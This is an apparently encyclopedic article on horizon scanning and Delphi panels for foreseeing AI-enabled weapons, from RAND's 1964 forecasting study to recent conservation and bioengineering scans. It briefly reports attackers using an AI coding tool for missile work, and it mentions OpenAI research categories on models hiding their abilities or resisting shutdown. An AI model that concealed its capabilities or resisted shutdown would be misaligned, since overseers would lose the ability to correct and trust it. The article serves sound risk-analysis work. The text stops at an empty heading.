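# Horizon scanning and expert brainstorming for new weapon threats from AI

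## What is horizon scanning, and why apply it to weapons that AI might make possible?

Horizon scanning is a structured search for early signs of threats or opportunities that few people have recognised yet. The method came out of futures studies. Conservation scientists publish a global scan every year, Singapore's government has an office for it, and Australian officials use it to spot animal diseases before they reach the country. Governments, AI developers and researchers have also used it, along with several related methods, to look for weapons that nobody has built yet but that artificial intelligence (AI) might make possible. They hope to think of a weapon before an attacker does, because defences can take years to build.

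Horizon scanning is part of foresight, the wider practice of mapping several possible futures without predicting which one will happen. A forecast, by contrast, states that a specific thing will happen by a certain date or with a certain probability. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge makes the same distinction in its guide to the method. It matters when judging results. If a forecaster says that a technology will arrive by 2030 and it doesn't, the forecast was wrong. A scan that lists ten possible threats isn't wrong in the same sense if eight never appear, because it didn't predict that all ten would, though people may be less inclined to read the next list. The distinction isn't strict in practice, since CSER's scanners also give numerical estimates, mostly of when an issue might emerge and how urgently it needs more research.

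Horizon scanning can be exploratory or issue-centred. In exploratory scanning, people look for the first signals of a change that nobody has yet identified (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, 2024). In issue-centred scanning, they start with a list of possible changes and look for further signals of whether each one is emerging.

An Australian case shows how issue-centred scanning works. The government uses a web-based system that gathers news, research and social media posts about animal and plant diseases, partly by searching for the names of diseases that already worry officials. The system found a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm, which had bought used equipment from an affected farm in France. Further investigation showed that oyster businesses ruined by the disease were selling their equipment to other countries. Officials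 already knew about the disease but not about this route, and Australia responded by requiring that all used aquaculture equipment be decontaminated on arrival.

Exploratory scanning has no such head start. The first annual conservation scan, in 2009, listed microplastic pollution. When researchers questioned conservation organisations the following year, more than three quarters had not heard of it, and so would not have known to search for it. Wintle and colleagues point out that most automated tools depend on the right keywords, so the user needs some idea of what to look for. They add that useful material may be behind paywalls or on private networks because it is commercially or politically sensitive, and weapons research is especially sensitive.

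Both kinds of scan are useful in work on AI and weapons. An analyst who tracks whether AI makes biological weapons easier to produce is doing issue-centred work, because biological weapons have been a recognised threat for a century. An analyst who asks whether AI could create a new threat category, meaning a class of weapon that defenders would have to plan for separately, is doing exploratory work, which is much harder.

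### Having the idea, sifting it, getting someone to act

Exercises on future weapons combine three jobs that call for different talents: coming up with ideas, rejecting most of them, and presenting the rest to someone with a budget, who must then act on them.

A varied group helps when coming up with ideas. CSER advises organisers to mix disciplines, professions, countries and prior beliefs, and even to secretly ask a few participants to argue against the emerging consensus. Sifting the ideas takes more detachment and more technical knowledge, because it involves telling hard engineering problems from impossible ones. Conservation scans usually judge ideas by novelty, plausibility and potential impact. The first two are hard to satisfy together, because the stranger an idea is, the less evidence there will be that it could work.

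That tension gets worse when the warning reaches an official. Wintle and colleagues cite Schultz, another writer on the method, who observed that governments profess to base policy on evidence, while horizon scanners look for issues on which the evidence is still thin. They also think that findings are more likely to go unused when researchers run a scan on their own initiative than when a decision-maker has asked for it. They treat the decision about what to act on as a separate exercise, which depends on values and so belongs to representatives of government or of the organisation concerned. For example, a scan can identify something that might happen within ten years, but it can't settle how much money a finance ministry should take from hospitals to prepare for it.

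A well-described idea for a weapon may help an attacker, so organisers can't simply circulate everything participants think of. This kind of risk, which arises from spreading true information, is called an information hazard.

### When a new technology becomes a threat

Most emerging technologies will never hurt anyone. An emerging technology becomes an emerging threat only when it provides a new technical capability, there is a vulnerability for that capability to exploit, some actors are able to exploit it, and the result is difficult to mitigate.

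Software that copies a person's voice, for example, is by itself only a capability, and it is useful for dubbing films. It becomes a threat where a bank accepts a voice as proof of identity, fraudsters can run the software, and the bank has no quick substitute for the voice check. If the bank adds a cheap second check, the threat shrinks even though the software works as well as before. A scan that covers only technology therefore examines only one of these four factors, and an exercise made up entirely of engineers will probably overrate the most ingenious technologies.

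The ability of the actors is especially hard for outsiders to judge because part of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. Someone trying to make a weapon may have complete instructions and still fail because they lack knowledge that experienced workers never thought to record.

One of the field's main disputes is how far AI removes that obstacle. Mitre (2025), of RAND, an American nonprofit that does defence research, discussed this in his testimony to US senators, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He accepted that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but said that progress in related fields is lowering the barriers to building one, and that AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as explain them, might do some of the work.

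A case from 2026 shows how AI can change which actors are able to work on an existing type of weapon. In *Using AI for Weapons Development*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) drew attention to a report by the AI developer Anthropic on a cell in northern Yemen that was working on rockets and missiles. The group used Anthropic's coding tool in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies of the model at once and gave each a role, as a manager might in a small engineering team. Software alone doesn't make a missile, and the programme's stated goals don't show what it achieved. Armies have planned against missiles for generations, so no horizon scan was needed to identify them as a threat, but the tool reduced the number of skilled people the group had to recruit.

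### Why AI raises the question now

For decades, a country could judge what its rivals might invent by looking at its own laboratories. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that this comparison is becoming less useful. In their account, rival states drew on the same science and faced the same shortages of talent and time, so American research gave a fair idea of what others could do. But AI systems can follow routes that people have not thought of and combine ideas from fields whose specialists never meet.

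There is some indirect evidence for that last point. Generous and colleagues cite a study by Sourati and Evans of how discoveries depend on networks of researchers. Sourati and Evans found that when the people who each knew one of the concepts behind an important materials innovation were several acquaintances apart, the gap slowed discovery by more than 50 percent on average, and by over a decade in some cases. The study measured limits on human researchers, and the Los Alamos group infers that AI escapes them.

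They also ask the reader to imagine an analyst in 2010 or 2015 trying to predict when certain breakthroughs will come. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predictions for the most complex protein structures rose from about 14 percent to 32 percent. At that pace, predictions would not have reached the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold achieved a few years later until the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional methods, a speedup that would have taken until 2045 through faster computers alone. Materials researchers had been finding about 2,500 new stable inorganic structures a year when AI produced nearly 400,000 candidates, or 160 years' worth.

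These successes were picked with hindsight, and extending a straight line is one of the crudest ways to forecast. They also concern well-known problems. Structural biologists knew about protein folding, for example, and were surprised only by when it was solved. People scanning for weapons have to worry both about known possibilities arriving at unexpected times and about weapons nobody has thought of.

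Generous and colleagues come closer to that second worry with an argument about cost. Suppose that half a dozen mathematicians, each paid 20,000 dollars a month, produce one promising idea a year for breaking a code. That idea costs perhaps a million dollars and will probably fail. An AI system can generate and test a thousand new algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Each AI attempt therefore costs less than a dollar, so it is worth making even if it is a millionth as likely to succeed as the human team's idea. Generous and colleagues call this "scientific strip-mining".

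The argument's stated condition is that answers must be easy to check. A computer can check whether an algorithm works, but testing a physical device takes materials, a test site and time, which makes the attacker's position look much less favourable. If the reasoning holds, surprises should come first in areas such as codes and software, and later in anything that has to be built and tested.

They conclude that a government cannot learn from theory what 100,000 AI agents working together on a supercomputer might find, so it has to run the experiment itself. A panel of human experts may share exactly the blind spot that the exercise is supposed to cover. But the same authors point out that it is often easier to give useful warning of a class of threats than to work out in detail how to create one, and a panel can give that warning without a supercomputer.

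AI developers had begun to talk in similar terms. In an April 2025 policy update, OpenAI wrote, "We are on the cusp of systems that can do new science" (reported by Axios in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025).

### RAND's wonder weapons

Mitre took the most dramatic version of this worry to the Senate in March 2025, drawing on a paper he had written the month before with his colleague Joel Predd. He thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, would pose five problems for national security. The first was the sudden emergence of a "wonder weapon", a capability that gives its first owner a decisive advantage. His example was a cyber capability so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses that its owner could strike first and leave the enemy unable to respond with a cyberattack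 of its own. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which draws on RAND's paper and on the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, lists other candidates: new weapons of mass destruction, defences strong enough to undo nuclear deterrence, and large swarms of coordinated drones.

Mitre separated the problem of wonder weapons from two others that are often discussed with it. One is the "malicious mentor", an AI system that walks non-experts through making dangerous weapons, so that more people can make them. The other is a gradual shift in military power as armed forces adopt AGI at scale. He noted that, historically, being able to adopt a new technology has mattered more than achieving the breakthrough first. That gives some reason to doubt wonder weapons, but Mitre still put them first on his list and wanted the government to search for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" by giving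 military operators AI systems and enough computing power to experiment with. He also wanted it to plan in advance for the possibility that China gets ahead.

Not everyone accepts that such a weapon is likely. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will give no country a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence. The task is enormously complex, the attacker can't rehearse it in the real world, and the defender has cheap countermeasures such as decoys, randomised behaviour and systems with no network connection. Fearon worries more about small groups gaining access to weapons of mass destruction. His argument seems strong, but it only covers nuclear-armed states. A new kind of weapon could do terrible damage to a country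 that had never planned for it without coming close to overturning nuclear deterrence.

Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same volume, adds that a wonder weapon need not exist to cause trouble. If leaders believe that a rival is about to get one, they may attack to prevent it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) treats the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage as a danger in its own right, because it drives an all-out race. A scan that publishes ten frightening but implausible weapons could therefore add to the fear Mueller describes, while one that sifts the list and rules out nine of them for good reasons may calm people down.

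### Somebody has to name the threat before anyone can test for it

AI developers test their systems extensively, but they have to know what to test for, so testing can't replace brainstorming. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for managing severe risks, sets five criteria that a capability must meet before the company tracks it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. "Net new" means that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021. "Measurable" means that the company can build or borrow tests that closely track the potential for harm, which it can't do for a weapon that nobody has thought of.

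An AI developer can respond quickly when a harm has already been identified. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. The test results had come in over the previous few days, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. It already had a category for cyberattacks, with tests and a threshold.

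The arrangements for harms that nobody has yet identified are less extensive. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of the policy, set up a workstream to find new categories of risk, which it called "unknown unknowns". The 2025 version added research categories for capabilities that might cause severe harm but do not yet meet the five criteria. The ones Axios listed concern a model's behaviour, such as whether it can hide its abilities or resist being shut down, and none is a new class of weapon.

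In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), outside reviewers then gave the policy 0 percent for identifying unknown risks. They found no procedure for spotting new kinds of risk before a model's release. The policy did provide for adversarial testing by human experts, but only after a model had passed a capability threshold, and not explicitly to look for unknown risks. The score measures the policy's written commitments, and OpenAI's staff may do a good deal of unrecorded work to imagine new risks. But in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the policy as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks from advanced AI.

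## How does a Delphi panel work, and what did RAND's 1964 panel say about future weapons?

A Delphi panel is a group of experts who answer questionnaires anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. RAND developed the method early in the Cold War and first used it to study atomic bombing. The mathematician Olaf Helmer and his colleague Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer arrived at a figure of up to 360. Dalkey and Helmer wrote in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963) that the method's purpose was to get the most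 reliable consensus a group of experts could offer.

The subject suited the method because nobody could look up the answer or wanted to run the test, but each of the seven knew something relevant. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, gave three reasons for not putting such a group in a room together. The person who talks most has a large influence on what a meeting concludes, though he saw very little correlation between how much people talk and how much they know. Much of the talk serves the interests of individuals and the group and does little to solve the problem. People also give way to the majority even when they have good reason not to.

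In a typical Delphi panel, the organiser starts with an open question and merges the replies into a list. In the next round, each member estimates something about every item, such as the year by which it will probably exist. The organiser then works out the median, which is the middle answer, and the two quartiles, which mark the bounds of the middle half of the answers. Everyone sees these three numbers, and the organiser may ask members whose answers fall outside the quartiles to explain why. The organiser shares their reasons without their names, and everyone may revise their estimates. The process ends when the organiser thinks another round no longer seems worthwhile.

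### Eighty-two experts look fifty years ahead

Gordon and Helmer used the method on a much larger scale for *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They set up six panels to forecast the next ten to fifty years, covering scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the respondents worked for RAND or advised it. The respondents included 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, five writers and one military officer. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke took part.

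Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, and an average of 14 or 15 panelists returned each one. Panels can now be far larger (one in 2026 had 272 experts), but the 1964 report is still unusually useful because readers can follow single items from round to round.

One such item is "chemical control over heredity". In the first round, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel for inventions that the world urgently needed and that seemed feasible within 50 years. They condensed the replies into 49 items, including this one. In the second round, each panelist spread a probability over a series of time periods for every item, and Gordon and Helmer used this to calculate the year by which that panelist thought the item had an even chance of happening. For control over heredity, the median year was 1993, with quartiles at 1982 and 2033, so a quarter of the panel expected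 it before 1982 and another quarter expected it after 2033, if at all.

Gordon and Helmer suspected that some of the disagreement was about wording. For the third round they narrowed the item to hereditary defects and asked anyone whose date was well outside the usual range to say why. The median moved to 2000 and the quartiles to 1989 and 2015. In the fourth round they told the panel that most members expected it by 2000, and passed on a minority's objection that doctors would have to intervene while an embryo was developing, when they couldn't reach it, so someone would first have to find a way to grow a foetus outside the womb. They also explained that the question was whether it would be feasible, regardless of what society thought of it. The median stayed at 2000, and the quartiles moved to 1990 and 2010. The gap between the quartiles had narrowed from 51 years to 26 and then to 20.

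Some of the narrowing probably came from the better wording, as Gordon and Helmer admitted, rather than from experts reasoning their way to agreement. Also, fewer than one in ten members of the science panel answered all four questionnaires, so the people who agreed at the end were largely different from those who had disagreed at the beginning.

It is also unclear whether the panel's forecast was right. Doctors first gave gene therapy to a child with an inherited immune disease in 1990, and regulators first approved a treatment that edits a patient's genes in 2023. The forecast holds up if the 1990 treatment counts, but it was more than 20 years early if only the 2023 approval does. Both treatments were for patients who had already been born, so the minority's objection was mistaken.

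### From 58 weapons to 32

Government secrecy about new weapons hampered the weapons panel but not the others. Panelists who knew about current projects had to hold back, and the rest didn't fully know what already existed. Gordon and Helmer thought a classified version of the exercise would have produced more ideas and more reliable dates. The panel was also small. Judging by Gordon and Helmer's figures, about 25 people took part at some stage, of whom ten answered all four questionnaires and nine answered only one.

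Gordon and Helmer asked the panel for major new developments in defence and military intelligence as well as weapons in the ordinary sense. The panel suggested 58. In later rounds, its members rated how effective and how feasible each one would be, from 0 to 10, and estimated when it would be ready. Gordon and Helmer dropped 26 that a majority agreed were very unlikely in the foreseeable future, not much use, or both. An idea could stay on the list if the panel was split on it, which may be why mind reading did.

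Gordon and Helmer asked the panel for two sets of dates for the weapons, one assuming that governments carried on as they were and one assuming a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, the panel thought that a crash programme would cut the wait by at least half. So a date for a weapon is partly a guess about what governments will fund. When Gordon and Helmer asked for a single date that took the chance of a crash programme into account, the precision of the answers fell by 30 percent.

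The final list is in order of expected date, from small nuclear weapons for ground troops to mind reading. The table below compares a sample of the list with what has happened since. The table's sorting is this reference's own, and another reader might well move some entries.

| On the 1964 list | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Lasers for range-finding and communications | Routine |
| Miniature sensors and transmitters for spying | Routine |
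| Computers that correlate intelligence | Routine |
| Battlefield computers, robot sentries, television surveillance | In use, though armed robot sentries are still rare |
| Directed-energy weapons, such as lasers that do damage | A few in service, decades later than the panel expected |
| Ground-launched defence against missiles | Effective against many shorter-range missiles, unproven against a large intercontinental attack |
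| Reconnaissance station in orbit | The Soviet Union flew crewed ones in the 1970s and gave them up; satellites without crews do the job |
| Dolphins that look for submarines | The US Navy trained dolphins, mainly to find mines and swimmers |
| Weather manipulation | The United States seeded clouds during the Vietnam War; a 1977 treaty bans most hostile uses |
| Lethal biological agents | A 1972 treaty bans them; the Soviet Union secretly kept a large programme |
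| Mass-hypnotic recruitment from the enemy's population | Nothing |
| Mind reading | Nothing that works as a weapon |

This is a decent record for a few dozen people answering questionnaires, but the clear successes are mostly extensions of things that existed in 1964. Engineers had built the first laser four years earlier, and the US Air Force was already using computers for air defence. The US Army had the first item on the list, small nuclear weapons for ground troops, before the panel met. The panel guessed about as well as anyone else about weapons that needed new science.

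A list's hit rate is the share of its items that later proved important. People preparing defences also need to know its coverage, which is the share of all later important developments that it included. The 1964 list seems weaker on coverage. It includes computers as tools for commanders and intelligence analysts, but it leaves out weapons that attack an enemy's computers, armed drones and precision-guided bombs.

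Gordon and Helmer wrote that a study like theirs "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected" and had to concentrate on narrowing down the dates of developments that people could already extrapolate from the present. They tried to get round this in the science panel by asking what the world needed, as well as where current technology was leading. They hoped this would catch some inventions that no trend pointed to.

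The weapons panel looked less far ahead than the others. Half of its median dates fell within about ten years, compared with 25 for the science panel. The panel on preventing war proposed 42 measures, but Gordon and Helmer considered none of its ideas significantly new. One participant told them the whole exercise was hopeless because the future depends on discoveries nobody has made yet.

The organisers of RAND's 1964 panel were surprised by several of the answers, including the prominence of weapons that would neither kill people nor destroy property. A panel can tell the person who runs it, or the official who commissioned it, about something that is common knowledge in a field they don't follow, but is much less likely to tell them something that no one on the panel has thought of.

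### Looking for weapons in other people's forecasts

Gordon and Helmer also went through the other panels' forecasts, which were mostly about civilian technology, and wrote down how an army might use each one. Anyone worried about AI could copy this simple method. Satellite communications would make it easier to command forces securely. Automatic decision-making, which the automation panel expected in management and national planning by about 1979, might help to direct combat. If anyone ever learned to control gravity, an army could lift the enemy's forces off the ground.

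They said these were their own extrapolations, not forecasts. Still, the exercise avoids part of the secrecy problem, since the experts on automation or space could speak freely about civilian work. It also brings in people who would never join a weapons panel. But it can't show that the military use would work, and the gravity example suggests how quickly the reasoning can go beyond the evidence.

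An undated CIA paper set out another, deductive approach, in which the analyst starts with the enemy's possible objectives and works back to the weapons, components and basic research that would serve them. According to the paper, weapons arising from new scientific advances are the most likely to surprise, and analysts lacked good ways to deal with so many uncertain directions of research.

The CIA's *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives* reports on a panel of agency employees with diverse backgrounds, held between November 1970 and April 1971. Panelists numerically rated how much priority they thought the Soviet Union would give to improving each of its strategic options over the next 5 to 15 years. Analysts were to use the results in forecasting Soviet weapons. The agency warned readers that the conclusions came from a particular method. The warning was fair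 because the panelists were Americans estimating Soviet wishes, and a group can agree closely about an adversary and still be wrong.

### Does a panel get closer to the truth?

One mathematical reason to ask a group is that taking its median answer does at least as well as half of the group, without anyone having to know which half. If the true answer is higher than the median, every answer at or below the median is at least as far from the truth as the median is, and those make up at least half of the answers. The same reasoning applies in reverse if the true answer is lower. Dalkey's data also showed the average error falling as groups grew, up to 29 people, the largest size he tried.

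All of this works with one round of questions. To find out whether further rounds add anything, Dalkey and his colleagues ran experiments in 1968 with students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. They asked questions that an almanac could answer, such as how many telephones there were in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but could make reasonable guesses, which the experimenters could check.

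After the students saw the group's median and quartiles and answered again, the median was closer to the truth on 89 questions, further away on 51, and unchanged on 80. This was a small improvement, and the feedback seems to have caused it. When Dalkey had a group answer again after 24 hours without a summary, nine medians got better and nine got worse. A group that waited half an hour did slightly worse.

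The comparison with meetings is less conclusive. In one experiment, small groups answered 20 questions, some by discussion and some by questionnaire, and the questionnaires gave the better answer 13 times. That result could easily be luck. Dalkey put more weight on its agreement with other experiments, and concluded that discussion at least showed no advantage over combining people's estimates.

Exchanging reasons, which many people find the most attractive part of the method, did not make answers more accurate when Dalkey tested it on students. He asked those with outlying answers to explain them, and passed the explanations on. He pointed out that the students were only swapping opinions, and that new facts might have helped. An expert on a weapons panel may well have facts that the others lack, so the result may not apply to such a panel.

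Choosing the most confident people didn't help either, because students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a question were no more accurate than their group as a whole. But a group's error on a question tended to be smaller when its average self-rating was higher, so an organiser can use that average to judge which answers to trust.

### Why agreement isn't accuracy

When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question in the 1964 study, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to about five eighths of its original size, and the weapons panel was close to that average. A panel can converge like this without becoming more accurate. If every member adopted the median from the previous round, they would agree perfectly, but the median would be as wrong as before.

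Real groups do a bit better than this, and Dalkey worked out roughly how. The students who stuck to their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed, so when the others moved towards the median, they brought the group closer to its better-informed members. Among people who started equally far from the median, those further from the truth also moved more, as if they half knew that something was wrong. But the median influenced how people changed their answers much more than the truth did.

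In the first round, a group's average error rose in proportion to how widely its members disagreed, so a wide spread was a good warning that the median might be far off. After feedback, the spread shrank a great deal but the error only a little. A group with a given amount of disagreement was now more likely to be badly wrong than one with the same amount in the first round. Dalkey thought the answers had converged too much. An organiser who publishes only the final round therefore makes the panel look more certain than its accuracy justifies.

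In RAND's 1964 study, clearer wording improved a question about AI but made the panel's forecast more confident and less accurate. Gordon and Helmer asked the automation panel when a machine would be able to understand a standard IQ test and score above 150. In the third round, the median answer was 1995, with quartiles at 1985 and 2025. For the last round, they explained that "understand" only meant being able to answer questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles narrowed to 1984 and 2000. Programs that could read questions of this kind and answer them well arrived in the 2020s, within the third-round range but well outside the final one.

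One example proves little, and Gordon and Helmer's own rule of thumb implied more uncertainty than this answer. They found that the gap between the lower and upper quartile dates was, on average, about as long as the time from the present to the median date. If the median date was 36 years away, the quartiles would be about 36 years apart, and a quarter of the panel would expect the development later than the upper quartile.

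### The case for dropping the method

Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, wanted governments and companies to stop using Delphi until someone had shown that it worked. RAND itself published the report. He had looked at about 150 studies and compared usual Delphi practice with professional standards for psychological tests and questionnaires.

His central objection was that feedback destroys independent judgement. Once panelists have seen how the others answered, statisticians can't treat their later answers as separate pieces of evidence. The apparent consensus could be the result of suggestion. He also complained that organisers often chose experts in ways that nobody could reproduce, asked vague questions, accepted snap judgements on complicated subjects, and rarely checked whether the forecasts had come true.

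He also doubted that experts deserved so much deference. One of his examples was forecasting America's gross national product, a subject with plentiful data. Professional forecasts between 1953 and 1963 were off by $10 billion on average, only slightly better than the $12 billion average error from assuming that each year's increase would equal the previous year's.

He also complained that a questionnaire should start from a map of its field, so that its items cover the whole field, but Delphi organisers seldom drew one. The weapons panel started with whatever occurred to its members. Its list might have been different if someone had asked them to consider every kind of target in turn, including computers. But a map drawn in 1964 could only have included targets that people then thought worth attacking.

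Sackman's conclusion was stronger than his evidence. He acknowledged that he had not reviewed every use of the method, and that he had suggested but not proved that most Delphi results were unreliable. He also judged panels by rules made for tests, where a researcher can give the same questions to a new sample and check the answers, which is impossible for a weapon that doesn't exist. But his point about independence is hard to dismiss, and Dalkey's experiments support it. Later evidence was more favorable to the method as a whole. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experimental research in 1999 and found that Delphi groups usually beat both ordinary meetings and simple averages of individual estimates, though they did not consistently beat other structured methods.

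Sackman did allow that Delphi might have some value as an informal way of exploring a problem. That exception matters a lot to anyone trying to think of new weapons, because a list of ideas to investigate can be useful even if its dates are wrong. Delphi causes problems when an official treats the final median estimates as predictions and buys equipment based on them.

### Letting people argue

A newer procedure, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), is meant to keep the benefits of a group without pressing its members to agree. As CSER describes it, participants meet in a workshop, argue openly about their differences and defend their probabilities to each other. Each then anonymously sends a final estimate to the facilitator, who combines the estimates. The result can show any remaining disagreement. CSER's researchers have used variations on the protocol in several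 of their scans, including work on biological engineering.

The protocol brings back the discussion that Dalkey wanted to remove. A forceful speaker can still sway the group, and people who have argued together for a day aren't fully independent even if they write their final estimates in private. Whether the protocol suits a search for new weapons probably depends on whether the organiser wants estimates or ideas. The worry about forceful speakers still applies to estimates of a date or a probability. The case for discussion is stronger when the goal is ideas, because someone with a strange suggestion can explain why it could work. Gordon and Helmer reached a similar view of their own study. They wished they had pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions and let the other panelists criticise those reasons, even if it took another round, because some of the items they dropped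 early might then have stayed in.

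## How does a horizon scan turn many suggestions into a short list?

A horizon scan usually uses the private, repeated scoring of Delphi panels, with a meeting between rounds. Ecologists developed this version for conservation. In 2006, President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote biofuels, and the European Union soon followed with similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental harm, which became apparent only much later. Sutherland and Ockendon, in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, recall thinking that someone might have foreseen the problem if anyone had been looking. The annual conservation scan began three years after Bush's announcement, and ten years on it still cost no more than £9,000 a year.

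### From 96 suggestions to 15

*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes the seventeenth scan in the series. The panel had 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers. Each submitted two to five little-known issues that might affect wildlife in the next five to ten years. The panelists also asked other people for ideas, consulting an estimated 700 between them.

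This produced 96 suggestions. The organisers removed six about changes in government funding, which were already happening and widely discussed. After merging duplicates they had 88. Each panelist then privately scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 on its novelty and potential impact. Scoring 88 items is tiring, so the organisers sent out the list in three different orders. They then converted the scores to ranks.

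The organisers replaced three issues because more than 55 percent of the panel had heard of them. They also replaced one that an earlier scan had covered and one that raised ethical concerns. But panelists could argue for keeping an issue that was too familiar or had ranked too low, and they saved one this way.

That left 35 issues for a workshop in September 2025. Beforehand, each panelist looked into four or five issues that others had suggested. Organisers usually give this job to people who aren't experts in the subject. According to Wintle and colleagues, they hope non-experts will have fewer preconceptions, and expect the experts to share what they know anyway. The panel discussed each issue and scored it again right after, and the 15 with the highest median ranks made the published list. One of the 15 came from the war in Ukraine, where drones leave behind long plastic cables that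 can kill birds and other animals.

It emerged before the workshop that two of the suggestions had been written with generative AI. The panel examined both more closely, and neither reached the final 15.

### The bioengineering scans

Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, followed much the same steps with 27 people from Britain and the United States. They started with 70 issues, discussed 34 and published 20.

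One difficulty was deciding how broad an issue should be. "Regulation of bioengineering" covers many smaller issues, so it tends to outscore any one of them, but it is too vague to help anyone make a decision. The organisers sent everyone an example written at five levels of detail. The broadest was research that people could use for good or harm, and the narrowest was a single symposium about pausing one type of it. They asked for issues at about the middle level, such as changes in how governments regulate that type of research. The same problem arises in a search for new weapon threats, where "misuse of AI" would probably outscore most specific threats but is too general to design a defence against.

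People also use scoring scales differently. One panelist may spread scores from 1 to 1,000 while another keeps them all between 400 and 600. To allow for this, the organisers turned each score into a z-score. They subtracted the panelist's average and divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely that panelist's scores were spread. A z-score of 1 means one standard deviation above that panelist's average, whatever range they used. The organisers then ranked the issues by their average z-scores.

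Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, repeated the exercise with 38 people from six continents. They collected 83 issues and took the top 41 to a workshop in Cambridge, where 25 of the panelists spent about ten minutes on each. At least two "cynics" had researched each issue in advance. The person who had proposed the issue had to stay silent until three others had spoken, which let the cynics open with a more neutral account. The final 20 included crops for changing climates, designing proteins to perform chosen functions, and the malicious use of drugs that act on the brain.

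The second round of scoring changed the list a great deal. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues took this as a sign that discussion had shifted people's views. Some of the change may have come from who attended, since a third of the panel missed the workshop, and the new scores weren't necessarily better. But if the organisers had taken only the top 20 issues to the workshop, nobody there would have discussed those 11.

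### How an average can lose an idea

The first cut is most likely to remove an idea that only one person on the panel understands. Suppose five people score four suggested threats from 0 to 100, and two threats will go forward for discussion. Four of the scorers are security generalists, and the fifth is a materials scientist who has suggested a threat based on an obscure development in materials science. The generalists can't judge whether it would work, so they give it low scores.

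| Invented threat | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 | Scorer 4 | Materials scientist | Average | Highest score | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated cyberattacks | 80 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 65 | 74 | 80 | 15 |
| Drone swarms | 70 | 75 | 65 | 65 | 55 | 66 | 75 | 20 |
| Forged military orders | 60 | 65 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 63 | 70 | 10 |
| The materials threat | 20 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 95 | 37 | 95 | 80 |

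If the organiser ranks the threats by average score, cyberattacks and drone swarms advance and the materials threat comes last. Even if the scientist gave the materials threat a score of 100, its average would rise only to 38, which is too low to advance. Z-scores leave the four threats in the same order, with the materials threat at about -1.0.

If the organiser ranks the suggestions by their highest scores, the materials threat comes first and cyberattacks second. The materials threat also comes first if the organiser ranks them by disagreement, measured here as the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Either method would give the scientist a chance to explain the idea.

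Averages can mislead because a low score can mean either "I know this won't work" or "I have no idea what this is". Organisers could let people leave an issue blank, but the materials threat would then have an average of 95 based on one person's opinion. Ranking by highest single score lets anyone get a favourite idea through by giving it 100. Ranking by disagreement also favours ideas that one enthusiast loves and everyone else correctly rejects. A reasonable compromise might be to fill most places by average score and save a few for ideas that do well on the other measures.

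Sutherland and Ockendon report that the conservation scanners have moved in the other direction, switching from mean to median scores to reduce bias. The median stops one extreme score from pulling an issue up or down. This helps if the scorer is biased, but it also gives a lone specialist even less influence. In the example, the materials threat has a median of only 25. The organisers say they have particularly struggled to find people with a good grasp of the wide range of new technologies, so a panel may well have only one person who understands a given idea.

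The option to rescue an issue gives some protection. Panelists in the 2017 bioengineering scan used it to keep two issues that were about to be dropped. Wintle and colleagues also advise organisers to check how far panelists agree, because combined scores can hide differences of opinion. They suggest Kendall's W, a statistic that runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Because it gives one figure for the whole exercise, an organiser would still have to look at the individual scores to find the materials threat.

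### Three rankings of the same issues

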